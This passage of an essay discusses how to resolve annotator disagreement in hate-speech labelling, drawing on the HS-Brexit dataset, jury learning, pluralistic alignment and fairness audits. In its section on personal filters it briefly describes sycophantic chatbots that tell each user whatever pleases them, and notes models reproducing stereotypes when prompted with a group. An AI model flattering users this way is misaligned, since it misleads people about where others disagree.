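|---|---|
| Written guidelines | Depends on the policy: "hateful" if it bans calling a religious group invaders |
| Majority of all six | Not hateful (4 to 2) |
| Full distribution | 33% hateful, 67% not hateful |
| Majority of the group targeted | Hateful (2 to 1) |
| Hateful if either group's majority says so | Hateful |
| Jury of 12 with 6 Muslim immigrants | Not hateful (about 8 to 4) |
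| Jury of 12 with 10 Muslim immigrants | Hateful (about 7 to 5) |
| Each user's own judgment | Hateful for T1 and T2, not hateful for the other four |

The jury rows assume that immigrant jurors vote "hateful" two times out of three, as T1 to T3 did, and that the other jurors never do.

On 62 tweets in the real corpus, all three immigrants chose "hateful" and all three researchers chose "not hateful". No tweet had the reverse split. The closest was one about deporting Anna Soubry, a British politician, which two researchers but none of the immigrants called hateful. Three people are too few to show how Muslim immigrants in general judge such posts, and the two groups also differed in occupation and annotation experience. But if the pattern holds more widely, the choice of rule will settle many disagreements in favour of the same group.

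### Written guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset makers should choose in advance between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. A social media company needs prescriptive labels, which apply its content policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive annotation for moderation.

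On this view, the vote on the example post doesn't matter. If the policy bans describing a religious group as invaders, T1 and T2 applied it correctly and the other four made a mistake. If the policy doesn't cover such language, the disagreement is a reason for its writers to add a clause. Twitter's policy, as Akhtar and colleagues quoted it in 2021, banned directly attacking people on the basis of religious affiliation. Reasonable moderators could disagree about whether "invasion" is a direct attack.

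Detailed guidelines make people more consistent. Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets. The group that received detailed guidelines reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.78. Agreement was much lower in the group asked whether they personally felt that a post was hateful (0.20) and in the group given only a short definition of hate speech (0.15).

Guidelines are also easier to contest than a majority vote, which comes without reasons. A user who thinks the "invasion" clause is wrong can read it and argue against it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns that boundaries set by aggregating opinions are hard to pinpoint and therefore hard to contest.

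Agreement among annotators shows only that they read a rule the same way, and they can apply a bad rule consistently. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the people who write the rules may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people take no part. Companies also don't always publish their rules. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of Facebook guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

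Shared guidelines don't always produce agreement. The six HS-Brexit annotators received the same instructions and training, but their kappa for hate speech was only 0.35 overall, compared with 0.58 among the immigrants and 0.43 among the researchers. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. This would show whether T1 and C1 relied on different guidelines or read the same one differently.

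Annotators' judgments also depend on how the question is worded. Fleisig and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people judged outfits against a dress code. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. A platform that asks annotators only about features, and infers violations from their answers, may therefore build a stricter filter than its annotators would want.

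### Counting everyone equally

Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight, so nobody has to decide whose opinion is better informed. It also has a long history as a democratic procedure. Fleisig and colleagues write that the views of all members are important when a community sets its own norms. They contrast this with medical labelling, where it would be unreasonable to ask people without medical training.

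The weakness of the democratic argument is that dataset makers don't poll an electorate but hire a handful of people per post, from a pool that may not resemble the users. Even if the pool were representative, the few people who label a post would seldom include anyone from the group it attacks. If 6% of annotators were Muslim immigrants and six random annotators labelled each post, 69% of posts would have no label from a Muslim immigrant. The filter's mistakes would also affect the six annotators very differently.

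Even a fair vote can leave the same group losing every time, and people usually accept a loss more easily if they might win the next vote. If the annotator pool mirrored the population, annotators who judged as the three immigrants did would be outnumbered on all 62 HS-Brexit tweets that split the annotators.

Fleisig and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "biased," a word researchers sometimes use to dismiss such minority labels. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If annotator T1 knows how people use the phrase "Muslim invasion" and the others don't, the average label may be the prejudiced one.

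*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a related criticism of chatbots trained on average preferences, but adds that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve minority views.

### Keeping the full distribution

Many perspectivists would rather keep the split than settle it. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. For a question x, an answer y and a population g,

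P(model answers y to x) ≈ P(a member of g answers y to x).

This is a sensible aim for a model that simulates a survey. A moderation filter can also use the shares, for instance to send contested posts to human moderators.

The shares alone don't determine what the filter should do with a post. If it hid a random third of posts like the example, it would treat their authors unequally for no reason. If it hid every post above a threshold, whoever set the threshold would settle the dispute, because the example would be hidden at a threshold of 30% but not at 50%.

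Developers who want a model to give each answer as often as people do must choose which population it should match. Sorensen and colleagues raise this question about general chatbots like ChatGPT, and note that a chatbot matched to a population would repeat harmful opinions as often as people in it hold them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the share of people who hold each opinion is also only an estimate.

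The usual tuning may move models away from this goal. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions. On questions from international opinion surveys, the distance between Llama 2 13B's answers and Americans' answers was 0.37 for the base version and 0.53 for the tuned version, where 0 means identical distributions. Most other models showed the same pattern. Occhipinti and colleagues found the opposite when models rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, so the effect probably depends on the task.

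### Priority for the people targeted

In 2023, Fleisig and colleagues gave two reasons for consulting the group a statement may harm. Its members suffer most if a filter leaves a harmful post up, and they are likely to have the most relevant experience. Akhtar and colleagues also suggested preferring a classifier trained on labels from hate speech victims, to "give voice" to them.

The two reasons support somewhat different practices. Annotators can share knowledge, which is an argument for letting them talk to one another. C1 may change their mind if T1 explains what "invasion" usually implies in such posts. But the explanation doesn't give C1 the same stake in the outcome, so the argument from harm supports giving T1's judgment extra weight even after everyone has heard it.

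Annotator T3 has the same background as T1 and T2 but disagrees with them. Outvoting T3 two to one brings back majority rule within a smaller group. The post's author also has a stake, as do readers who want to see political arguments that other people find offensive. A rule based only on the targets' interests would leave out both.

The target of a text can also be hard to identify. The immigrant annotators in HS-Brexit have no special claim to judge the tweet about Anna Soubry. Another tweet calls Islam and white progressives the two biggest evils in the world, so it has at least two targets. In 2023, Fleisig and colleagues addressed this with a model that first predicts which groups a text may harm and then predicts how members of those groups would rate it. If the first prediction is wrong, the model prioritizes the ratings of the wrong groups.

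Akhtar and colleagues propose another option, an "inclusive" classifier. They train a separate classifier on the majority labels of each of two groups and count a post as hateful if either classifier labels it hateful. This lets any group's objection count, but the rule flags more posts as groups are added. If each of ten groups independently objected to 3% of posts, the rule would flag 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% of them.

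In their experiment, the classifier trained on the immigrants' labels reached an F1 of 0.736 for hate speech, compared with 0.730 for the inclusive one and 0.684 for one trained on labels from all six annotators. The test set had only about 168 tweets, of which perhaps 16 were hateful, so a few tweets could account for these differences. A higher score also can't show that a rule is fairer, because the test labels depend on a decision about whose judgment counts.

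Giving priority to the judgments of people targeted by abuse means asking them to read a lot of it. Fleisig and colleagues warned in 2024 that this can be an undue burden, especially if the resulting system serves them no better.

### A jury chosen by the deployer

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who deploys a classifier choose whose judgments it reflects. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The deployer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example twelve people of whom half are women and a quarter are Black. The system draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings and averages those ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median result.

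The argument for this method is that every classifier already has an implicit jury, usually one that nobody chose. In the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used, the average comment's implicit jury was 74% White. The method makes deployers choose the jury deliberately, and other people can criticise their choice. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. For the example post, a jury with six Muslim immigrants would need four more to reach a majority for "hateful".

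Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries and could analyse 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the implicit jury and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

Compared with a standard classifier, the moderators' juries changed 13.6% of decisions on average, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators more than usual. Some of these changes probably came from switching models rather than from the juries' composition, since jury learning also predicted ordinary aggregated ratings better than the standard classifier did. Running jury learning with the original mix of annotators (the implicit jury) would have separated the two effects.

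A jury's verdict depends as much on the voting rule as on who the jurors are. Gordon and colleagues count a comment as toxic if its average rating is at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose four members of a jury of twelve rate the example post 3 and the other eight rate it 0. The average is 1, so the system classifies the post as toxic even though two thirds of the jurors gave it the lowest possible rating.

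Sorensen and colleagues express this choice as a welfare function. If a decision has utility uᵢ for juror i, its overall value to n jurors is

w = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n]^(1/(1−α)),

where α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1. With α = 0 this is the average utility. As α grows, the result approaches the utility of the juror who does worst.

Suppose leaving the example post up has utility 0.1 for T1 and T2 and 1 for the other four, while hiding it has utility 1 for T1 and T2 and 0.5 for the others. Maximising average utility means leaving the post up, by 0.70 to 0.67. Protecting the worst-off person means hiding it, which raises the lowest utility from 0.1 to 0.5. But annotators don't report utilities, so we know from T1's label that T1 finds the post hateful but not how much seeing it would hurt T1.

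Gordon and colleagues concede that a deployer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and Fleisig and colleagues added in 2023 that deployers may choose jurors who confirm their own opinions. The jurors also never meet, and the system simulates their votes from old labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that such predictions are worst for people who often disagree with others, so the system may poorly simulate a juror chosen to represent a rare viewpoint.

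### Fitting the individual user

A platform could avoid choosing between groups by giving each user their own filter. The filters would hide the example post from T1 and T2 and show it to the other four. No user would be outvoted, and each filter could learn from its user's past choices, which predict labels better than demographics do. Sorensen and colleagues would allow such customisation within common guardrails.

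A personal filter works best when a post harms only the people who read it. If the example post encourages someone to attack a mosque, hiding it from T1 doesn't make T1 safer. Fleisig and colleagues argued in 2024 that personalisation only shifts the difficult question to when to personalise, because a model that adapts to its user may also support misinformation the user believes.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that chatbots must do more than vary their answers to respect different values. A chatbot that tells T1 the post is hateful and tells C1 it is harmless would please both, but neither would learn that others disagree. The paper argues that chatbots should keep such conflicts visible and hold a position under pressure unless the user gives a reason to change it.

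Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable if it can faithfully adopt a given perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as one form of steerability. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines another, following an organisation's own policy. In one of the domains it studied, models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organisation's. A model could therefore reach the right decisions for reasons that the organisation would reject. Steering by group also has a problem with faithfulness, since models often change their answers when a prompt names a group, but the new answers may reproduce a stereotype.

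The remaining kind of pluralism in the roadmap is Overton pluralism, in which a model presents every reasonable answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable. If asked about the example post, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot could explain why some readers find "invasion" dehumanising and why others see a crude argument about immigration policy. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to answer like this, whereas earlier work combined several models that each represented a community.

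A filter can't present several answers, because it has to either block or allow each item. Even a chatbot, which can present several, needs a limit on which answers count as reasonable, or it will give a fringe opinion the same space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that language models had difficulty doing this.

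### Objections to using groups

Several of these rules rely on groups, and T3 illustrates the most familiar objection, that members of a group don't all think alike. Gordon and colleagues respond by modelling individuals and showing deployers how much juries with the same composition disagree. This avoids assigning one opinion to all Muslims and makes the ecological fallacy less likely. But the system must still return a single decision, which a deployer may read as the group's opinion.

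Fixed categories cause trouble even for people who use them carefully. In the jury experiment, two moderators chose "Other" to mean that anyone could fill the seat, but the system treated it as a request for people who identify as "Other". Gordon and colleagues had to exclude their juries from the analysis. If a dataset keeps every annotator's label separate, later users can at least regroup the annotators when the old categories no longer fit.

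Deciding which groups should count is harder. HS-Brexit's two groups differ in religion, migration history and occupation all at once. For hate speech, splitting the six annotators this way gave an average P-index of 0.14, the highest of any split. For stereotypes, another split scored slightly higher, at 0.15 against 0.14. If researchers chose whichever groups differed most, the groups would therefore change from task to task. The people a system may harm are a better starting point, because researchers can identify them before seeing any labels.

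Fleisig and colleagues found in 2024 that perspectivists often assume demographics capture the important differences between annotators. They argue that other factors, such as annotators' first language or how much they use social media, may matter more for some tasks. For example, Venezuelan image labellers made apparent errors because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations, which metadata on age and gender alone would not have shown.

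Perspectivists also tend not to say which disagreements they would accept. Almost nobody wants a filter to reflect the views of people who approve of violence against immigrants. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should begin with minimum requirements that no preference can override, and accepts that this rules out many preferences people really have. Such requirements would protect minorities even where most annotators were hostile to them. Someone must still decide what the requirements are, and the paper argues that negotiation is unlikely to be enough, because parties whose values violate the requirements could write those values into the agreement.

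Another objection is that a rule giving T1's label more weight than C1's because T1 is a Muslim treats two people unequally because of their religion. Its defenders can answer that the weight depends on the post, and that Christian annotators' labels would get more weight if a post attacked Christians. Annotators also lose little when their labels count for less, since a filter is meant to serve its users.

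That defence doesn't extend to giving users different filters because of their religion. Suppose a platform hid the example post from T3 because T3's profile listed T3 as Muslim. The platform would be overriding T3's own judgment because of what other Muslims think. A setting that T3 can choose avoids this and doesn't require the platform to know anyone's religion.

The last objection is that perspectives are irrelevant to matters of fact. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. They count an answer as correct if it can be verified conclusively or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds agree with it. Only the first test is reliable, because an overwhelming majority can be wrong. Where evidence settles a question, a model shouldn't change its answer to suit a group.

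Many labelling tasks combine facts with choices about categories. Fleisig and colleagues would accept either "painting" or "bird" as a label for a painting of a bird, but not "cat". Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they assessed. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) argues that people construct even apparently factual labels through shared guidelines. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) traces how recruitment, task framing and automatic filtering influence the result before anyone labels an item. These arguments show that people choose the categories, but not that every answer is equally good once the categories are clear.

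### Why an audit needs group membership

Earlier experiments found that demographics do little to predict how a new annotator will label a text. Dataset makers still have a reason to record them, because auditors need them to check whether a system fails some groups more often than others. A large difference in failure rates can exist even when group membership predicts almost nothing about individuals.

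Suppose a filter leaves up 30% of the posts that Muslim annotators call hateful, but only 20% of those that other annotators call hateful. If a tenth of these labels come from Muslim annotators, the overall miss rate m is 21%. With p as the group's share and d as the gap between the miss rates, membership explains

p(1 − p)d² / [m(1 − m)] = (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1²) / (0.21 × 0.79) = 0.5%

of the variation in misses. A model that tried to predict individual misses would guess "no miss" for everyone, with or without their religion. Yet the filter fails Muslim annotators half as often again as the others.

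The figure is low partly because the group is small. If the groups were equal in size and had the same two miss rates, membership would explain 1.3%. A test of predictive power therefore makes a problem look less important when it affects a smaller minority, even though it affects each member just as badly.

Averages over many topics can also hide a gap between groups. The 62 tweets that fully divided the annotators make up only 5.5% of HS-Brexit. Fleisig and colleagues argued in 2024 that hearing people from different backgrounds is important regardless of how well demographics predict their judgments, because they may differ on particular subjects even if they usually agree.

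Mehrotra and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 rated the politeness of emails using a few human examples, its estimates for three age groups were wrong by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The error was 16.3 points for people aged 50 and over. That figure is uncertain because the sample contained few people of that age, but nobody could have calculated it without the annotators' ages.

Annotator IDs alone can show that a model does badly for annotators who often dissent, but not whether those annotators mostly belong to one group. To check this, a developer can ask a separate panel of annotators to label a test set and answer demographic questions, and keep demographics out of the training data. This exposes fewer people and makes it easier to restrict access to the sensitive answers.

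### What an audit can justify

A gap is a good reason to collect more labels from the group concerned, check the guidelines for unclear clauses, or stop saying that a filter reflects what "people" find hateful. If the gap is large and the possible harm serious, it may justify delaying a release.

Annotator metadata can't show which group is right. When groups disagree, a single decision can't match both equally well. Leaving the example post up contradicts two of the three immigrants and none of the researchers, while hiding it contradicts one immigrant and all three researchers. The groups' error rates differ by 67 percentage points either way, so the filter couldn't meet an auditor's demand for equal error rates on this post.

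Auditors learn more from a long series of contested posts. If the filter's decisions match the researchers' judgments on all 62 tweets that divided the groups, its owner should have to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as a policy that protects harsh criticism of immigration. Most fairness evaluations in this field are descriptive, as Xu and Jurgens note, so someone still has to judge which of the differences they report are wrong.

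Annotator metadata also cannot show whose posts a filter removes. If a filter's labels often differ from those of Black annotators on texts in African American English, the filter may be removing too many posts by Black authors, but an auditor would need information about the posts' authors to confirm this.

Using demographic attributes in an audit also doesn't justify using them to predict what particular people think. If a platform rewrites a rule because an audit found a gap between groups, it can apply the new rule to everyone without knowing any user's religion.

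### Who should decide

No voting formula can make these decisions on its own. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites well-known limits on combining conflicting values, including results like those of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of plausible conditions. Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options, so it doesn't cover a choice between hiding a post and leaving it up. It can apply when a platform may also add a warning or show the post to fewer people. The paper also cites work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh on who has the authority to choose and in which contexts.

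More options can still make a dispute easier to settle. Fleisig and colleagues suggested in 2024 looking for outputs that satisfy several preferences at once. A click-through warning would keep T1 and T2 from seeing the example post unexpectedly and leave it available to everyone else.

Some decisions, however, need one binding rule. For these, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) asks whether affected communities have authority over what developers measure, how developers combine disagreeing views and when developers may impose a rule. This standard is harder to meet than having diverse annotators. Annotator T1 could label a thousand tweets for HS-Brexit without having any say in what counts as hate speech or what a platform does with the labels.

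For moderation, written rules seem the best basis, because users can read them and appeal against them. The platform should write them with representatives of the groups most often targeted by abuse and of the people whose posts it might wrongly remove. It can then use descriptive labels from both to test whether the rules work as intended. A small forum can reasonably leave more decisions to its members, within the law and the platform's minimum standards.

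A company that deploys a filter remains responsible for the filter's decisions. Gordon and colleagues worry that platforms could blame unpopular decisions on the jury to avoid taking a position. They recommend that deployers publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders test how other juries would decide. They also suggest a procedure for challenging the choice of jurors, like the one American courts use for objections that a lawyer has excluded jurors on improper grounds.

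Safety systems for chatbots raise both factual and moral questions. Chemists should judge whether an answer would help someone make a poison, and a demographic vote on this would be pointless. But whether a joke about refugees is acceptable is a moral question, and the developer of a widely used chatbot decides it for people in many countries, most of whom had no part in the decision. The developer should at least publish the standard it uses, consult the people the jokes are about, and let users choose a stricter setting for themselves.
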